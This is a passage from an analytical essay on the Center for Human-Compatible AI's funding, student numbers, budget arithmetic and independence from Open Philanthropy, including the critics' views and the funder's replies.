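The intake seems to have fallen too. Twelve of the listed students entered in the three autumns from 2020 to 2022, and six in the next three. The renewal came in January 2021, early enough to affect admissions that autumn, but no later class is as large as that of 2020. Recent classes may still grow, since students can join CHAI partway through a degree, as Shah did. Russell reported only two new graduate students for the year to April 2023, but the list now has four who entered in autumn 2022. Late arrivals could narrow the gap, but they would have to double the recent classes to close it.

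CHAI grew most in the number of people who come for a short time. Around 2020 it had about seven interns a year, according to Founders Pledge, and it had 21 interns in spring 2025. Its annual workshop had 85 guests in 2019 and was due to have about 250 in 2026.

The fall in central staff from five to three may partly reflect a change in whom CHAI counts as staff. It employed two research engineers in 2020 and may have included them, but it now lists its engineer as a researcher.

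### What CHAI has published about its spending

CHAI has published much more about its research than about its money. Russell's 2022 report has a section with "funding related info" in its heading, but the section covers new colleagues, visitors and workshops and gives no amounts. In 2026 the menu on CHAI's website listed only one annual report, for May 2022 to May 2023. The menu omitted the 2020 and 2022 reports, so it may have omitted a later one too, but a donor who relied on it would find no annual report for more than half of the renewal's five years.

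A donor comparing research groups needs to know at least their budgets and reserves. Larks, a pseudonymous writer who published annual comparisons for donors, set out in *2019 AI Alignment Literature Review and Charity Comparison* to judge each organisation's output against its budget, and its reserves against its budget for the following year. A group with $3 million in reserve and an annual budget of $1.5 million, for instance, could last two years without new money, so a donor might decide another group needed help sooner.

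This method suits an independent charity better than a university centre. Russell reported that CHAI's researchers published 54 papers in the 18 months to the end of 2021, or 36 a year. Dividing the founding grant's yearly average by 36 gives about $31,000 a paper. But his list of publications includes work by an affiliate's group at Arizona State University, whose salaries CHAI probably did not pay, and by students with outside fellowships. Including these people makes CHAI's papers look cheaper than they were, and would also inflate a headcount.

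### The funder's forecast for 2018

In August 2016 Open Philanthropy estimated a 50% chance that, two years later, CHAI would both be spending at least $2 million a year and be considered by at least one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers to have a reasonably good reputation.

CHAI probably missed the spending target. Even if it had spent none of the founding grant in its first two years, it could have spent an average of only $1.85 million a year from the grant over the remaining three. It could have spent $2 million in one year, but it couldn't have kept that up without other donors.

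Other known funding would not easily have filled the gap. BERI had budgeted about $161,000 a year for contractors to work with CHAI, and Russell's Leverhulme grant averaged $150,000 a year. Adding the founding grant's average brings the total to about $1.42 million a year. Russell also had about $620,000 from the Future of Life Institute and DARPA, but this would have closed the gap only if he had saved nearly all of it for 2018, and most of it was already committed in 2016. CHAI was also still hiring its central staff in its second year.

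Open Philanthropy did not define what it would count as CHAI's spending, and a broad definition could reverse this conclusion. Eight established professors had their own research grants, and if Open Philanthropy counted their related projects, the total may well have passed $2 million.

The reputation target was much easier to meet, because it required only one favourable adviser. Founders Pledge praised CHAI's reputation, but it relied on the judgement of current and former Open Philanthropy staff, including Daniel Dewey, who assessed CHAI favourably in 2017. Founders Pledge also disclosed that it had received unrelated grants from Open Philanthropy. Its praise is therefore poor evidence of what AI researchers in general thought. But the forecast concerned only Open Philanthropy's own advisers, so Dewey's opinion is relevant, though it is unclear whether a staff member counted as an adviser.

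CHAI's work had received some outside recognition by the deadline. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, had accepted its paper on inverse reward design in 2017. The paper treats the objective a designer writes down as evidence of what the designer wants, not a complete statement of it. Founders Pledge also credited CHAI with introducing cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine helps a person while learning what that person wants. But the first paper on it appeared in June 2016, two months before CHAI opened, so the founding grant did not pay for the idea.

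The forecast probably did not come true, because CHAI seems to have met only one of the two conditions. We can infer little from this about Open Philanthropy's judgement, because a forecaster who gives even odds gets the same score whether or not the event happens.

### What $2.39 million a year can buy

The 2021 renewal averages $2.39 million a year, or about $2.17 million after overhead at the funder's 10% limit. Suppose a doctoral student costs $90,000 a year in pay, benefits and tuition, a postdoc $110,000 and a staff member $150,000. These are round numbers, not Berkeley's published rates, and a director should replace them with the campus's current figures. The workshop cost, about $1,000 per guest, is a Founders Pledge estimate from around 2020.

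| Item | Number | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Doctoral students | 12 | $1,080,000 |
| Postdocs | 3 | $330,000 |
| Central staff | 3 | $450,000 |
| Workshop guests | 200 | $200,000 |
| Travel, computing and other costs | – | $114,000 |
| Indirect costs at 10% | – | $217,000 |
| **Total** | | **$2,391,000** |

On these assumptions, the renewal pays for about half as many students as CHAI had in 2020. The same $1.08 million would support 15 students at $70,000 each but fewer than ten at $110,000. CHAI could have supported more by hiring fewer postdocs or holding a smaller workshop, but supporting 25 at about $87,000 each would have used the entire grant.

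Overhead matters nearly as much. Berkeley does not charge its full research rate of 60.5% on every direct cost, but if it had, only $1.49 million would have been left. The difference would pay for more than seven of the twelve students.

Russell thought in 2016 that CHAI's budget could eventually reach about $7 million a year, 2.9 times the renewal's annual average. If it were spent in the same proportions, that amount would support about 35 doctoral students, nine postdocs and nine staff. Prices have risen since then, so the gap is wider after adjusting for inflation.

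### Why CHAI stayed much smaller than Russell hoped

CHAI stayed far below $7 million a year, probably mainly because nobody offered it that much. The identified private support since the launch, including money for BERI's work with the centre, averages about $2.5 million a year over ten years. But a shortage of money doesn't explain why student numbers didn't rise when the main grant doubled.

Limited faculty time is a better explanation for that. Twelve graduate students and five of the seven research fellows name Russell as an adviser, so he appears to be responsible for 17 people on top of his other commitments. A grant can pay for another student much more easily than it can add a professor to supervise one.

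The growth in interns supports this explanation. CHAI's entries show interns working with doctoral students and postdocs rather than professors, so the centre could take more interns without using much more of Russell's time. His time was not an absolute limit, though. Five of the twelve students who name Russell as an adviser also have a second adviser, in most cases a Berkeley professor who is not a CHAI investigator, and CHAI could probably have arranged more such partnerships.

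The evidence on whether the length of the grants affected admissions is mixed. A cautious professor would admit more students just after a five-year award and fewer near its end. CHAI's list has only one student who entered in 2025, a few months before the earlier of the renewal's two possible end dates. But the largest class on the list entered in autumn 2020, when the founding grant had less than a year left and the renewal was still months away. Either the professors expected the renewal or they had other ways to support those students.

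University rules probably had little effect on student numbers, because Berkeley routinely admits doctoral students and appoints postdocs. The rules were more of an obstacle to hiring engineers and short-term staff, but CHAI could get many of them through BERI.

Competition from AI companies is easy to exaggerate. Of the 15 former doctoral students on CHAI's alumni list, six work for large technology or AI companies, including two each at Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Another runs his own company, five work for non-profit research or training organisations, and three are professors. Nearly all would have left CHAI when they finished their degrees anyway, and Open Philanthropy had hoped the centre would supply the field with researchers.

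Losing employees is more damaging, but few of CHAI's departures look like cases of a company outbidding a university. Around 2021, one engineer left for Google and another for a master's course, an operations assistant became a data engineer at a smaller firm, and the director of partnerships began a doctorate at Oxford. Alex Turner, who left for Google DeepMind after a fellowship from 2022 to 2023, is a clearer case. Companies also competed for the professors' time from the beginning, since Pieter Abbeel worked at OpenAI during CHAI's first year. Nobody can count the people who took a company job instead of applying to CHAI, but they may outnumber the known departures.

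The renewal may also have paid for more research time instead of more people. If a student who had been teaching to earn a living could now spend those hours on research, CHAI would have got more work done without adding anyone to its list. A funder could check this at the next renewal by asking how many terms each student had taught and who had paid for the terms when they didn't teach.

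## Judging how independent CHAI was of its main funder

Open Philanthropy supplied about 86% of the identified private money for CHAI and for BERI's work with it, but that figure doesn't settle how independent the centre was. Independence also depends on who controlled CHAI, who chose its research, and whether it could have survived without Open Philanthropy. These are separate questions, because a donor with no legal power over a centre can still influence what it studies, and a centre that chooses all of its own research might still have to close if the donor leaves.

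The grant agreements would show who had legal control, including whether the funder could approve appointments, read papers before publication or end a grant early. The best evidence on the choice of research would be CHAI's proposals, any changes the funder asked for, and the projects that researchers dropped because they expected no funding. Judging whether CHAI could survive without the funder would require its accounts and the end dates of its staff's contracts. None of these documents is public. The indirect evidence is fairly good on legal control, weaker on survival and weakest on the choice of research.

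### Legal control

CHAI is part of UC Berkeley, so Open Philanthropy could not dismiss Russell, appoint a professor or admit a student. Open Philanthropy's public notices list no conditions beyond the purpose and length of each grant, though a sponsored award could have carried other conditions.

Tenure further protected some of the professors, who would keep their jobs and salaries if a donor left. Anca Dragan probably lacked this protection in 2016, when Open Philanthropy listed her as an assistant professor, a rank that American academics normally hold before they get tenure. CHAI's postdocs, engineers and research scientists had no such security, so they had more reason than Russell to worry about what the funder thought of their work.

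Each of the two main grants ran for five years, so Russell did not have to satisfy the funder every year. This protection weakens as a grant gets older, because a director in the fifth year needs the next award as much as one funded by annual grants. CHAI and BERI also went back to Open Philanthropy between the large awards. Open Philanthropy made at least one new award for CHAI's work in five of the seven calendar years from 2016 to 2022, so the relationship was closer than two five-year grants would suggest.

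### Who chose the research

The grants' public wording let the researchers choose what to study. In 2016, Open Philanthropy listed four topics that the centre "may focus on", and Good Ventures described research that CHAI "intends to conduct" and that the funder expected to help build the field. Open Philanthropy said the 2021 renewal was for research and training "related to potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence", which covers nearly everything CHAI was founded to do.

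Russell was also worried about AI before CHAI received its founding grant. The reading list that Founders Pledge attached to its recommendation of CHAI includes a 2015 open letter on research priorities for "robust and beneficial" AI, which carries the names of Russell and Bart Selman, later one of CHAI's co-investigators. It also includes a July 2015 *Science* profile of Russell titled "Fears of an AI pioneer". The grant came more than a year after the profile, so it cannot have caused his concern.

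Open Philanthropy chose him largely because of that concern, writing in 2016 that he seemed unusually focused on AI risk, "particularly the specific risks we are most focused on". This is selection, which is different from steering. A malaria charity that funds a biologist who already studies malaria has selected her, and she now does more of what she wanted to do. If she then drops a study of mosquito nets because the charity prefers vaccines, the charity has steered her, even if nobody there ever mentioned nets.

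All the public evidence about Russell is consistent with selection, meaning that Open Philanthropy funded him for work he already wanted to do. There is no sign that it asked him to start, stop or change a project. But public sources would rarely reveal steering, particularly the kind in which a researcher guesses what a funder wants. In *Evolution of my views on potential risks of advanced artificial intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) explained that Open Philanthropy had designed its process to "put major weight on the views of individual leaders and program officers", so a grantee would know whose opinion matters. The funder, now called Coefficient Giving, says in *Key Writings on AI Development From Our Staff* that it has no "institutional view" on AI. That makes an official line less likely, but a grantee could still try to please a particular programme officer.

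To measure steering, a researcher could compare how a professor's topics changed after a grant with how topics changed among similar professors who received none. The comparison group is needed because people change topics for many reasons, and AI changed so much after 2016 that most people in the field probably did. This method would work badly for Russell. Open Philanthropy picked him because it knew of no comparably senior academic with the same focus, so there is hardly anyone to compare him with. It might work better for doctoral students, who are more numerous and have less settled interests. They are also easier to steer, since a student who needs a stipend may choose the topic that comes with one.

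CHAI's later moves into recommender systems, policy and inequality are some evidence that its members could follow their own interests. The evidence is weaker because we don't know whether Open Philanthropy paid for this work, and some of the money probably came from elsewhere.

A funder's choice of whom to support can still change a field without changing anybody's mind. If a rich donor funds only professors who worry about catastrophe, those professors will train more students, hold larger workshops and publish more than colleagues who worry about something else, though all of them may be sincere. I think this is the more serious concern about CHAI, but it is about the funder's effect on universities and doesn't imply that Russell lacked independence.

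### Critics of the funder and its replies

Most published criticism of Open Philanthropy is about this wider effect. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) reported that the organisation was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks through the non-profit Horizon Institute for Public Service. Critics in the article feared that these fellows would shift lawmakers' attention from bias, misinformation and privacy to distant threats.

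One of those critics, the Berkeley AI researcher Deborah Raji, said of the network, "They're so organized, they're so homogenous in their ideology". Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, worried about students because viewpoints they pick up early "get locked in place for a long time". Politico did not name CHAI, and its complaint about congressional staff has little bearing on a group of professors. Venkatasubramanian's point does apply to CHAI, since Open Philanthropy funded the centre partly to train students.

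Nitasha Tiku of the *Washington Post* reported on campuses directly in a story that also ran in the Anchorage Daily News as *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023). She wrote that Open Philanthropy had spent nearly half a billion dollars on a "pipeline of talent" to fight rogue AI, including a fellowship worth up to $80,000 a year for student leaders. Timnit Gebru, who used to co-lead Google's ethical AI team, told her, "The conversation is just hijacked". Tiku did not name CHAI either. She mentioned Berkeley only because a Stanford student envied its younger faculty who worked on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act on human values.

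Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, replied in both stories. He told Tiku that harms such as algorithmic racism deserved a robust response and came from the same problem as the larger risks, which was AI systems not behaving as their programmers intended. Open Philanthropy had concentrated on the larger risks because others were neglecting them. He told Politico that it also funded many people who did not particularly share its concerns about catastrophe. An Open Philanthropy employee, commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Washington Post article about EA university groups*, welcomed the students' interest and credited Tiku with letting the organisation respond to several points before publication.

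Levine's argument from neglect was good in 2016, when the specialist groups were still small, but it gets weaker as the funder's own spending grows. A common root also doesn't mean that the same research will help with both kinds of harm. A method for learning what one person wants from a robot may do nothing for someone who was refused a mortgage because of a biased model.

Both stories also contain evidence that people who receive Open Philanthropy's money do not always come to share its views. Open Philanthropy gave Paul Edwards and Steve Luby, two Stanford academics, more than $1.5 million to launch the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative. In 2023, Edwards still considered climate change a bigger threat than rogue AI. Asked whether AI could take over enough computers to end humanity, he said, "Not happening". He had come to accept that the subject deserved some attention, but he attributed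 that change of mind to ChatGPT and later models.

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is a closer comparison with CHAI, because it is a university centre with the same dominant donor. Open Philanthropy gave it $55 million ahead of its 2019 launch and another $42 million in 2021. A CSET spokesperson told Politico that the centre had "complete and independent discretion" over its projects and recommendations. Any grantee would say so, but an individual donor's review of AI groups, *Where I Am Donating in 2024*, partly confirms it. Michael Dickens (2024) wanted to fund work on extinction risk, but he looked briefly at CSET's publications and found them mostly tangential or unrelated to it. If Open Philanthropy had been directing CSET's research towards extinction risk, its own main worry, he would probably have found more relevant work.

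These cases make heavy-handed control less plausible, but we can't learn much about CHAI from them. Edwards's independence was easy to see because he disagreed with his funder in public. Russell mostly agreed with his, and outsiders can't distinguish an independent scholar who agrees with a donor from one who is afraid to disagree.

### Whether CHAI could have lost its main donor

CHAI depended on Open Philanthropy from the beginning, because Russell would not have announced the centre without substantial new money and Open Philanthropy knew of no other likely source. Open Philanthropy's staff understood the danger of relying on one funder. In its donation suggestions from late 2016, Lewis Bollard, who worked on farm animal welfare, said that it was paying roughly half of one animal charity's budget and wanted to avoid being "the overwhelming funder of any group". Daniel Dewey, who worked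 on AI risk, wrote that he preferred that Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute keep several sources of funding.

Bollard also cited the public support test, a US tax rule under which many charities must show a broad base of donors. The rule doesn't constrain a centre like CHAI, because its donors give to Berkeley, which has thousands of other sources of income. The centre can therefore depend almost entirely on one donor without any legal consequence.

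CHAI's other identified private donors gave about $3.36 million over ten years for the centre and for BERI's work with it, excluding the grants Russell held before the launch. That averages $336,000 a year, or 14% of what the 2021 renewal provided annually. After 10% overhead, it would pay for three doctoral students at $90,000 each and leave about $35,000 for everything else.

These donors gave well above their average in one period. Between September 2020 and the end of 2021, they committed about $2.57 million, slightly more than the renewal provided in an average year. A determined director could perhaps have replaced Open Philanthropy's money for a year or so. But about 85% of the $2.57 million came from Jaan Tallinn, so CHAI would still have depended on one dominant donor. His identified gifts for CHAI's work stopped in early 2023.

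CHAI had few other funders to turn to. Inside Philanthropy's *Important But Neglected* reported in 2019 that Open Philanthropy had given over $110 million to work on AI risk, which made it potentially the largest funder in the field. A centre that loses Open Philanthropy's support also has to explain the loss to smaller funders, who may assume that Open Philanthropy knew something they didn't.

Without its main funder, the centre would have kept its professors, but it would probably have lost most of what made it more than an informal group of them, including its postdocs, engineers, interns and central staff. BERI could not have kept many of these people on, because its work for CHAI relied on the same donor.

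A reserve would have given CHAI more time, but it is hard to build one from a large grant when the funder normally wants unspent money back. Small unrestricted gifts are more useful for this. The best time to start saving them is during a secure five-year grant, when the director has little immediate need for them.

### How independent the endorsements were

A centre that wants new donors needs an endorsement from someone other than its main funder. Two charity advisers recommended CHAI, but both relied on Open Philanthropy, its main funder.

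Founders Pledge called Open Philanthropy its "research partner" and gave that organisation's high opinion of CHAI as the first reason for its own recommendation. It named Daniel Dewey as the expert it deferred to in this area. Dewey introduced himself in a 2017 talk, *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, as the programme officer in charge of the subject at Open Philanthropy. He investigated the $200,000 grant that Open Philanthropy recommended for CHAI in 2019 and three grants to BERI for its work with the centre, starting with the one in Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — Core Support and CHAI Collaboration*. The four grants totalled $1,558,890. Dewey knew CHAI well, but when he praised it he was also defending his own decisions.

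Founders Pledge also wrote that Russell was more focused on the extreme risks of AI than any other comparably senior mainstream researcher. This repeats Open Philanthropy's 2016 grant notice almost word for word, and Founders Pledge cites the notice in a footnote. A donor who read both pages might think that two organisations had compared Russell with his peers, when only Open Philanthropy had.

The recommendation still has some value. Founders Pledge disclosed its sources and its own grants from Open Philanthropy, so readers could discount its opinion accordingly. It also listed facts that donors could check for themselves, such as papers at a leading conference and former members' jobs at Stanford, Princeton and MIT.

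Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate and points them to charities, says in *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (CHAI)* that it used to recommend the centre because Founders Pledge had evaluated it. The page also cites CHAI's research output and its funding from Open Philanthropy as signs of cost-effectiveness. Giving What We Can was therefore passing on Open Philanthropy's judgement both by citing its funding and by relying on Founders Pledge.

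Giving What We Can later took CHAI off its recommended list but continued to accept donations for it. It had decided to recommend only charities endorsed by evaluators it had investigated and chosen to rely on. It reported no new finding about CHAI, so the removal, like the original listing, was not a judgement of the centre's work.

Dickens judged CHAI without relying on Open Philanthropy. He generally took its funding of an AI policy group as a mild warning, because he distrusted its judgement on policy. One commenter objected that a funder's poor judgement doesn't make its grantees bad, and Dickens agreed that looking at a group's work should override the rule of thumb. He described CHAI as doing mostly technical research and some advocacy, which was essentially Russell using his standing to call for regulation. Dickens preferred to fund advocacy, but doubted that more money would produce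 more of it at CHAI, because he didn't think Russell was "personally funding-constrained".

In his three-sentence review of CHAI, he says almost nothing about the quality of the research. Oliver Habryka's explanation of the Long-Term Future Fund's 2020 grant is a better model, because he set out his doubts as well as his reasons for supporting it. A donor learns more from one assessment like that than from several recommendations that depend on the same programme officer.

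Outsiders have also had less information since 2019. Karnofsky wrote that December that the funder was "no longer publishing all potentially relevant relationships", in a note reposted by Gertler (2019) in *Open Philanthropy Staff*. The notice for CHAI's 2021 renewal lists no personal ties between the funder's staff and the centre, but after that change the omission is not evidence that there were none.

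### Posts at AI companies

AI companies are another outside influence on CHAI's professors. Pieter Abbeel worked at OpenAI during the centre's first year, and Anca Dragan and Satinder Singh Baveja have both worked at Google DeepMind. These jobs can help safety research, because companies have models and computing power that a university can't match, and a professor inside one may persuade it to adopt a safer method. They also make professors dependent in a more personal way than Open Philanthropy's grants did. The grants paid mainly for other people's work, whereas a company pays the professor's own salary, may give them shares, and can forbid them to discuss what they have seen.

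This could affect research on questions the company has a stake in, such as whether its latest model is safe to release. It seems less likely to affect a paper on the mathematics of learning human preferences. The danger to CHAI as a whole also depends on how much of its work the professor supervises. Most CHAI students name Russell as their adviser, so a company post held by an investigator in Michigan probably matters less than one held by someone who runs a large group at Berkeley.

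Universities' conflict-of-interest rules deal mainly with this personal kind of dependence. They generally require professors to disclose outside jobs and financial interests, and they limit how much time full-time faculty can spend on other work. They are poorly suited to a centre that depends on one foundation, because the people at the centre may have no financial interest in the foundation. Russell could comply with every such rule while one donor provided nearly all of CHAI's private income.

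CHAI's main funder had close ties to AI companies, so its philanthropic funding may not have balanced their influence. According to Politico, Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz took part in a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021. Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy sat on Anthropic's board, and Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Levine replied that the OpenAI grant was for safety work and bought no shares, that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic, and that it was "misguided" to suppose that money motivated the funder or its grantees.

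Moskovitz promised to put any returns from Anthropic back into philanthropy, which answers the charge that he was trying to enrich himself. But the money available for future grants may then rise and fall with Anthropic's value, and a safety researcher who depends on those grants may one day have to criticise the company. There is no public evidence that this has affected anyone at CHAI.

Both kinds of dependence would be easier to judge if CHAI disclosed more. Its published faculty list could include each professor's current positions at companies, and its published sponsor list could include the amount and end date of each large grant. Adding these details would take little extra work.
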